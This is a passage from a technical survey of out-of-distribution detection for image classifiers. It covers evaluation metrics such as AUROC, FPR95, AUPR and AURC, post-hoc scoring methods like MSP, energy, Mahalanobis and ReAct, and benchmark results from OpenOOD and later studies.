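For a person who has to look at every flagged image, what matters is how many flags are right. Here it is natural to count OOD as positive. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the system flags. F1 combines the two:

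F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of images that are OOD. The table shows how a detector that flags 80% of OOD images and 5% of ID images performs on 10,000 images when 40% of them are OOD and when 1% are.

| | 40% OOD | 1% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images flagged | 3,200 of 4,000 | 80 of 100 |
| ID images flagged | 300 of 6,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
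| Precision | 91% | 14% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| OOD share of accepted images | 12% | 0.2% |

Both columns show the same detector, with the same AUROC and FPR95. At 1% prevalence, about six of every seven flags are false alarms, but a much smaller share of the accepted images are foreign than at 40%. Whether the detector is good enough therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed foreign images do more harm.

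The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all thresholds. Researchers usually compute it as average precision, which adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall since the previous one. With OOD as positive, the nine photographs give

¼ · (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7) = 0.83.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is 0.85 when in-distribution (ID) images are the positive class. This version is called AUPR-in, and the version with out-of-distribution images as the positive class is called AUPR-out. If each ID photograph appeared ten times, AUPR-out would fall to 0.59, while AUROC would stay at 0.825.

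A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of test images in the positive class. With the 45,000 ID test images of ImageNet-1K, the random baseline for AUPR-out is about 52% on SSB-hard but 12% on NINCO, which is much smaller. A lower AUPR-out on NINCO therefore doesn't show that its images are harder to detect.

### Tied scores and models that give only one point

Generative models often give many images exactly the same confidence. Suppose 90% of ID images score 100 and the rest score 0, while 20% of OOD images score 100 and the rest score 0. A random ID image then beats a random OOD image with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The two tie at 100 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and at 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Hence

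AUROC = 0.72 + ½ · (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.85.

FPR95, however, is 100%. It is measured at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID images. A threshold of 100 accepts only 90% of them, and any threshold low enough to accept more accepts every image, ID or OOD.

This cliff appears in published results. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.57% and an FPR95 of 100% for the open model InternVL2-76B, with iNaturalist photographs as the OOD set. On a smaller sample from the same benchmark, they report an AUROC of 96.43% and an FPR95 of 2.20%. This difference in FPR95 would occur if most scores took one of two values, and slightly fewer than 95% of ID images had the high score in the first sample but slightly more than 95% did in the second.

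AUROC also depends on how ties are counted. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes an optimistic rule that counts every tie as a success and a pessimistic one that counts none. In the example above, the optimistic rule would give 0.98 and the pessimistic one 0.72. The standard rule counts each tie as half a success, but researchers who write their own code should check that it does this.

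Another remedy is to break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends for selective prediction. In the example, the system would then accept a random half of the images that scored 0, and FPR95 would be 0.2 + ½ · 0.8 = 60%. This is more informative than 100%, but few users would want a system that accepts tied images at random.

Trained classifiers can produce ties too, through rounding. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that softmax outputs close to one often round to exactly one, which erases the order among the most confident answers. They used the largest softmax output to separate the right and wrong answers of a vision transformer, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for the same network was 69.3% with 16-bit numbers, 85.9% with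 the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A comparison that uses 32-bit softmax scores may therefore make the older method look much worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or first dividing the raw outputs by a constant.

A model that answers only with a label or "unknown", as in Wang and Nalisnick's main tests, has in effect a score with two values. If it accepts 90% of ID images and 20% of OOD images, those two numbers are its whole result. They form a single operating point, and the user can't move a threshold to accept fewer foreign images. One can still compute an AUROC by joining the point to the corners of the plot with straight lines:

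AUROC = ½ · (1 + 0.9 − 0.2) = 0.85.

But this puts the model at a disadvantage against a detector with graded scores. If the scores of ID and OOD images followed two normal distributions of equal width, a detector that also accepted 90% of ID and 20% of OOD images at one threshold would have an AUROC of about 0.93, even though it would perform no better than the model at that threshold. It is fairer to set the graded detector's threshold so that it also accepts 90% of ID images, then compare the shares of OOD images that the two systems accept.

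### Setting a threshold without foreign images

The owner of a system rarely knows which foreign images will arrive, so the threshold usually has to be set using ID images alone. With 1,000 labelled photographs of known classes that were not used in training, the owner can compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. A threshold at the 51st score accepts the 950 photographs that score at or above it, or 95%.

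The acceptance rate on new images will differ somewhat from 95% because the 1,000 validation images are a sample. Its standard error is √(0.95 · 0.05 / 1000), or 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 100 validation images, the range would be about 91% to 99%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large validation set and a conservative threshold based on a confidence bound.

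This procedure controls how many known images the system rejects, but not how many OOD images it accepts. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the thresholds of two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, so that each flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector missed. One of the OOD sets consists of scenes from the LSUN collection.

| Detector | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | House numbers |
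|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.3 | 11.4 | 50.9 |
| SNGP | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

ODIN used the same threshold in each column, but it missed 4% of the images in one set and half of those in another. If the researchers had tested only on Tiny ImageNet, they would have preferred ODIN. They suggest tuning the threshold on either ID images or a separate OOD set not used in the final test. When they tuned it on CIFAR-100, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers but flagged nearly 20% of the CIFAR-10 images.

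A threshold can also fail because the known images change. If a new camera lowers the scores of all photographs, the system will reject more than 5% of ordinary cats. In a related test, Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using an algorithm that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most 15% of accepted answers will be wrong. The guarantee held on new images from the same source but began to fail when they corrupted the images. One can check for such a shift by statistically comparing the features of incoming images with those of the validation set, but this requires a batch of images. With a generative model, changing the prompt or the model version can also shift the scores, and the owner should then set the threshold again.

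### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95%, and 54 of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60%, and 20 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so ECE is 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 10 = 7 points. On a test of OOD images alone, where every label is wrong, ECE is the average confidence.

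A low ECE doesn't mean that the scores are useful for rejection. Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements, because a threshold only needs the scores to be in a good order, whatever their values. Kim and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.4% for the open model LLaVA-v1.6 on ID images that it labelled correctly only about 2% of the time. It had rejected most of them, so its confidence in the known classes was presumably close to zero too, matching its low accuracy.

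### Catching foreign images and catching wrong answers

When a classifier mislabels an ID image, AUROC for OOD detection is higher if the system accepts the image, because it shows a known class, but a user who wants correct labels would rather reject it. Jaeger and colleagues call rejecting such errors failure detection. They argue that in much of the research on OOD detection, this is the stated goal, but the evaluation measures how well a system separates ID from OOD images.

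The best detector for one goal can be worse for the other. Suppose the sorter receives 1,000 known images, of which it mislabels 100, and 100 foreign images. Detector A accepts all the known images and rejects 90 of the foreign ones. Detector B rejects 80 of the foreign images and 90 of the mislabelled known ones. A is better at OOD detection because it catches more foreign images and flags no known ones. But 110 of the 1,010 labels that A's user receives are wrong (10.9%), compared with 30 of 930 for B's user (3.2%).

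A system's coverage is the share of images it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here A's coverage is 92% and B's is 85%. Moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare confidence scores from several research fields on six image datasets. The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. It compares the largest softmax output with the Mahalanobis distance, a score from OOD research that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

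| Test images | Largest softmax output | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The figures are comparable only within a row, because every foreign image counts as an error and raises both. The Mahalanobis distance does better on two of the three sets of new classes but worse whenever the images show known classes. In their full study, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a method can do better on new classes but worse on known ones: uncertainty about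 which known label is right differs from uncertainty about whether the image belongs to any of them.

In failure detection, each model makes different mistakes and so has a different set of errors to detect, which matters when comparing models as different as a ResNet and GPT-4o. A poor classifier may make many errors that are easy to flag, and so get a high AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet ranked its errors better than a rival method based on random dropout, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate and gave a lower (better) AURC on both datasets. They recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both accuracy and ranking.

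A later paper from the same group withdraws that recommendation. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For example, ten answers could be ranked from most to least confident, with two of them wrong. If the errors are first and last, a random right answer outranks a random wrong one half the time, and the selective risk averaged over the ten levels of coverage is 0.30. If the errors are fourth and fifth, the ranking is worse, because a right answer outranks a wrong one only 37.5% of the time, yet the average risk falls to 0.19. The average is higher in the first case because the most confident answer is wrong, which makes the selective risk 100% at the lowest coverage and inflates it for several levels after that.

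Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all images instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, follows from the accuracy and from the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, which they write as AUROC_f:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)².

It gives 0.10 for the first order of the ten answers and 0.12 for the second, so the better ranking now gets the better score. When they reanalysed the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, the three best of 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC had given a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. The earlier study's rankings of methods with close scores are therefore unreliable, but a gap as wide as 70 against 158 is unlikely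 to come from a handful of images.

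## Scoring images with a trained classifier

A detection score for a trained classifier such as the ten-class ResNet can come from two places in the network. The last layer receives a list of numbers h that describes the image, known as its features. A ResNet-50, the usual test network for ImageNet, has 2,048 of them. The layer turns them into the raw class outputs, known as logits:

z = Wh + b.

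W and b are weights learned in training. Most detectors compute a score from the logits, the features or both after training, so researchers call them post-hoc. They don't require retraining or changes to the labels, so someone with a working classifier would try them first.

### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

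S(x) = max_i p(class i).

This method needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it achieves an AUROC of 88% on near-OOD images. *AOE* (2026), which uses the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, reports an FPR95 of 48% for the same test. Under OpenOOD's convention, this is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images.

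ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, modifies MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

p_i(x; T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and how far the maximum falls below one depends mostly on the strongest losing class. At T = 1,000, all losing classes count about equally, and the score ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. For example, at T = 1 an image with logits (8, 2, 1) has a higher maximum than one with logits (8, 2.5, −4), 0.9966 against 0.9959, because its runner-up is weaker. At T = 1,000 the second image scores higher, 0.3353 against 0.3348, because its third logit is much lower.

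ODIN then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class ŷ, and scores the altered image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_ŷ(x; T)).

Liang and colleagues found that this step tends to raise the scores of known images more than those of foreign ones. The step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network for each image. T and ε also have to be tuned, usually on a sample of foreign images.

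The energy score, proposed by Liu, Wang, Owens and Li in 2020, is cheaper because it uses only the logits and needs no extra data:

S(x) = log Σ_i exp(z_i).

Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of this sum, so a low energy marks a known image.

Suppose one image has logits (8, 2, 1) and another has (4, −2, −3). Every logit of the second image is lower by four, so the differences between classes are the same, and softmax gives both images a maximum of 0.997. The log-sum-exp values are about 8.0 and 4.0. If the first image shows a cat and the second a centipede, MSP cannot separate them but the energy score can. The two scores are related by

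log Σ_i exp(z_i) = z_max − log p_max,

so the energy score adds the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

This helps only if known images have higher logits than foreign ones. Training doesn't guarantee that, because the usual loss depends only on the differences between logits. If the overall level of the logits is unrelated to whether an image is foreign, the energy score doesn't improve detection and can make it worse. For example, logits of (8, 7, 7) give a score of 8.55, higher than the 8.0 for (8, 2, 1), although their probability is spread over three classes and the MSP is only 0.58. The energy score is also useless when a service returns only probabilities, because using their logarithms as logits gives a log-sum-exp of zero for every image.

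### Distances between features

Two images can produce similar logits from quite different features, so the next step is to compare an image's features with those of the training images. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around the class means. The squared distance from class c and the resulting score are

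M_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), S(x) = −min_c M_c(x).

Suppose there are only two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). An image at (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, while one at (0, 2) has 4/0.25 = 16. Both images are two units from the mean, but the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance because known images vary much less in that direction.

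This method needs the labelled training images only once, to compute the class means and the covariance matrix. For a ResNet-50 and the thousand ImageNet classes, these contain about six million numbers, which take little storage. The method assumes that the features of every class are spread around their mean in the same way, and that the directions in which known images vary least are useful for detecting out-of-distribution ones.

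Two later versions try to repair its weaknesses. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts M_0(x), the distance from a single cloud fitted to all training images together:

S(x) = −min_c [M_c(x) − M_0(x)].

This reduces the weight of features that are unusual for the training set as a whole but unrelated to any class. The other version, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before fitting the clouds, so differences in length don't affect the distance.

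The nearest-neighbour score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes no assumption about shape. It scales features to length one, finds the k-th closest training image and uses the distance to it:

S(x) = −‖h̃ − h̃_(k)‖.

Here h̃ is the scaled feature vector of the new image and h̃_(k) is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. The method needs known images but not their labels. Storing ResNet-50 features for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes about ten gigabytes, and every new image requires a search through them. One can keep a smaller sample instead. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to extract private information from the stored features.

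### Reshaping the activations

A third group of methods changes the features before computing the logits, then applies the energy score. The features in question are the activations of the network's units, which are zero or positive in a ResNet. In foreign images, a few of these activations are often unusually large. ReAct, published in 2021, therefore cuts every activation down to a maximum value c:

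h′_i = min(h_i, c).

ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes most of the activations instead. In the variant called ASH-S, it sets all but the largest ones to zero and multiplies the survivors by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest ones).

SCALE multiplies by the same factor but keeps all the activations.

Suppose that a known image has activations (3, 2, 2, 1) and a foreign one has (5, 1, 1, 1), and that only the single largest activation goes in the denominator of r. Both sums are 8, so r is 8/3 for the known image and 8/5 for the foreign one, and the scaling factors are about 14.4 and 5.0. If each image's top logit was 4 before SCALE, and we ignore the constant b, the logits become about 58 and 20. With SCALE, the energy score separates two images that it would otherwise have scored almost equally.

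This works only if the activations of in-distribution images are spread more evenly than those of out-of-distribution ones. That is often true of ResNets trained in the standard way, but not of all image classifiers.

These methods need a threshold or a percentage, which researchers usually choose using foreign images. Researchers can instead treat some of the known classes as foreign during tuning. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that ReAct on a ResNet-50, tuned with 50 held-out classes, had an average AUROC of 77.5% on the two near-OOD sets and 92.8% on the three far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues, who tuned ReAct on real foreign images, got 77.4% and 93.7%. Holding out up to 200 classes changed the overall average by only about half a point, so not having foreign images seems to be a small obstacle for ReAct.

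### Uncertainty about the network itself

All the scores so far come from one network with fixed weights. But many different settings of the weights would fit the training images about equally well, and they may disagree about a new image. A Bayesian neural network represents this by a probability distribution over the weights w, given the training data D, and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

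Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational methods approximate it by learning a mean and a spread for each weight, which roughly doubles the number of values to learn and makes training harder.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is easier to add. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step and is normally disabled after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times and average the results. Training takes no more computation than usual, but scoring an image with 20 runs takes 20 times as much. The network must also have dropout layers, which a standard ResNet lacks.

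A deep ensemble, introduced by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell in 2017, consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Training and running five members takes five times as much computation as one, but the members can learn quite different solutions, whereas the dropout samples all come from a single trained network.

With M sets of predictions p_1 to p_M and their average p̄, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

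H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

H is entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and one bit when two classes are equally likely. The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, measures how much the members disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table applies this decomposition to an ensemble of two networks that classify images as cat or dog.

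| Image | Member 1 (cat, dog) | Member 2 (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise hides the animal | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Members disagree | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged prediction is 50% for each class in both rows, so MSP computed from the average is the same for both. In the first row, both members have learned that such images are ambiguous. In the second, each member predicts a different class with high confidence, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. But both members might also label a centipede "cat" with 99% confidence. The formula would then give almost no uncertainty of either kind, so agreement between members is only weak evidence that their prediction is reliable.

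A variant that needs less compute draws many slightly different sets of weights near those of one trained network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does this with a noisy form of gradient descent, and measures how far the resulting class probabilities for an image differ from the original ones. On the CIFAR benchmarks of OpenOOD, the online version is competitive with the best post-hoc scores but doesn't surpass them. An offline version beats them on far-OOD images.

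#### Calibration under corruption

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested whether such methods stay calibrated when the images change, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared ordinary softmax outputs, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and variational approximations. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant, chosen to give good calibration on clean validation images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Other tests used rotated and shifted MNIST digits, text and advertising data.

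Accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse as the corruption became stronger, regardless of the method. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its advantage on corrupted ones. This is understandable, because a constant that corrects confidence on clean images won't necessarily do so on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and about five members gave much of the benefit. Variational methods looked promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but were difficult to use on larger datasets.

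The study's ranking is now mainly of historical interest, since its networks predate vision transformers and most large-scale pre-training. Its results are still a good reason not to assume that a model calibrated on clean images will be calibrated on noisy ones. The main image results concern known classes under covariate shift, so they support using an ensemble more strongly for the noisy cat than for the centipede.

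### Training with examples of foreign images

If post-hoc scores are not good enough, one can retrain the classifier with examples of what it should reject. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich developed in 2018, adds a term to the usual training loss:

L = −log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′).

The first part is smaller when the correct label y for a known image x gets a higher probability. The second part, weighted by λ, applies to an outlier x′ and is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. If the ten-class sorter gives an outlier a 91% chance of being a frog and 1% for each other class, the second part is 4.15 before multiplying by λ, compared with 2.30 if every class gets 10%. After training, MSP can serve as the score because the network has learned to spread its probabilities across the classes for outliers.

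Outlier exposure needs a collection of outliers that contains no known classes, and assumes that what the network learns from them will apply to other unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outliers from 597 ImageNet categories. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for MSP without outliers. One of the near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, resembles those outliers, although it shares no categories with them. On far-OOD images such as digits and textures, the gain was less than four points. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%.

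This pattern suggests that training on outliers helps the network recognize images like those outliers, but not out-of-distribution images in general. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had concluded in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, that extra data seemed unnecessary or needed more study, even though its outliers overlapped with the test categories. The method is easier to justify when a system's owner can collect realistic out-of-distribution images than when they have to guess what such images will look like.

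### What OpenOOD v1.5 found

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods under the same conditions, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a selection of these methods. LogitNorm is a training method that removes the influence of the logits' overall size from the loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
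|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

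No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, but it scores about 13 points below MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images. Nearest-neighbour scoring does well on CIFAR-10 but falls below MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD sets. The energy score improves on MSP by four points on ImageNet's far-OOD images but doesn't improve on it for near-OOD images, so the logit level seems to help only with the easier images. The ImageNet figures come from a single network, so small differences between methods may not hold for others.

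Post-hoc methods have raised far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet by more than ten points over MSP, but near-OOD AUROC by only two. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because near-OOD images are harder to detect and partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. But far-OOD images aren't always easier. On CIFAR-100, MSP has an AUROC of 77.8% for far-OOD images and 80.3% for near-OOD images.

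Changes to training help most on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and RotPred (which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated) beat the best post-hoc scores by about two points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, they don't beat post-hoc scores applied to an ordinary network. Most training methods reduce accuracy on known images by less than a point, but some reduce it much more. For example, CSI, which uses contrastive learning, reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77% to 62%.

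Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, combines well with post-hoc scores. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP by 1.5 points and that of ASH by 4.0 points. ASH with AugMix reached 82.2%, the best near-OOD result in the study on that benchmark. AugMix also helped in the full-spectrum test. Combined with SHE, which compares features with stored class patterns, it reached 69.7%, compared with 60.8% for MSP on an ordinary network.

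Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that classify ImageNet about five points more accurately than the ResNet-50 and found no clear improvement in detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. MSP and ReAct add almost nothing to the network's running time, whereas the implementations of ASH and nearest neighbours could be orders of magnitude slower.

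The main results table includes neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, so it can't show whether using five networks is worth the extra computation compared with using one network and a better scoring method.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on six benchmarks. Recent studies suggest that even six rankings are too few, because the best method also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different augmentations, losses or training schedules. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely between networks.

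The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training recipes that blend images or soften their labels, which make features sparser and bring the largest logits of known and OOD images closer together. The decline is largest for ReAct and SCALE because they rely on the activation patterns that ordinary training produces. For networks with elaborate training, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, which checks whether correlations between features in layers throughout the network stay within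 the range seen on training images.

They also measured how much each score reacts to classification errors. The table gives AUROC in per cent across the 56 networks.

| Score | Right against wrong labels, known images | Correctly labelled known images against OOD | Mislabelled known images against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

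GRAM accepts known images whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. This is ideal for pure OOD detection, but it means GRAM is no better than chance at detecting the classifier's mistakes. MSP is better at detecting those mistakes and worse at pure OOD detection, which agrees with the results of Jaeger and colleagues.

The evidence for GRAM is more mixed than this study suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured 61.7% for it on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images with a standard ResNet-50, both below MSP. Krumpl and colleagues' OOD images included digits, clothing and synthetic patterns, which could favour GRAM, and the two implementations may also differ. GRAM was again among the top three methods, with ATS and ViM, on *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions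 of variation in the training data.

A well-established improvement may not carry over to another network. For an ImageNet classifier in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), ReAct and the plain energy score both average 87.95% AUROC over the five usual OOD sets. On the same network, ViM averages 90.31% and MSP 86.07%.

The strongest recent results come from larger networks with extensive pre-training. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. The table shows results for EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and the highest classification accuracy of the eight. FPR95 here treats ID images as the positive class.

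| OOD images | Lowest FPR95 (%) | Detector | Highest AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | ViM | 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | Mahalanobis++ | 98.8 |
| NINCO | 16.9 | Mahalanobis++ | 96.7 |
| Textures | 21.2 | Mahalanobis++ | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | ViM | 92.7 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | Mahalanobis++ | 84.2 |

AUROC averages 94.7% on the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, about 16 points more than ASH achieved with a ResNet-50. The gain is smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best detector for each set after seeing the test results, whereas a system's owner has to choose one in advance. Second, EVA02-L was trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K, which supplied SSB-hard's categories, so SSB-hard's images are probably not new to the network even though they fall outside the thousand-class label set.

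The last row is a new test built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project checked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people examine these again, using descriptions from GPT-5.4, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the label set. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray".

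The best supervised classifier, DINOv3-7B with the relative form of Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4% of these images at the 95% threshold. The worst, the ResNet-50, accepted 80.2%. With only 655 images, the sampling error is up to 3.9 points either way, so DINOv3-7B's 0.6-point lead over EVA02-L means little. Some version of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks. The Mahalanobis distance was close to chance on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, but it is among the strongest methods here, with a change to how it scales features and different underlying networks.

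Fi-ImageNet-1k is an unusually severe test, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already accepted each image under a wrong label. A detector also gets little help from photographic style, since the known and foreign images were collected the same way. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, so the classifier may have been trained on other fish labelled "electric ray" and learned to accept them.

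## Why a classifier's uncertainty misses some unfamiliar images

Even the best classifier tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k accepted almost two thirds of the foreign images. In a 2025 ICML position paper, Li and colleagues argue that a better formula can't remove such errors, because the usual scores measure the wrong thing. Scores computed from the logits, such as MSP, mostly measure how clearly one known label outscores the others. Scores computed from the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The user wants to know whether the image comes from a different distribution, but a foreign image can have both a clear label and familiar features.

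Training a network to tell cars from trucks rewards features that separate those two classes, but not features that separate both from dogs. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks and then gave it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on the dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

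### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is about which known label fits an image, from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the image is in-distribution at all. A known image can have high label uncertainty, as when an ImageNet photograph shows several of the thousand classes. Human annotations record how many labels fit each photograph. When Li and colleagues compared only the multi-label photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the thousand classes, the logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. This confusion matters less for failure detection, because a classifier may well mislabel a photograph that shows several classes.

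Unfamiliar images can also have low label uncertainty. On the striped category of the Textures dataset, the logit scores performed at about chance. MSP also performed poorly in broader tests, with an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD sets.

### Familiar features and irrelevant ones

Using features instead of logits doesn't help if the network never learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck), which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

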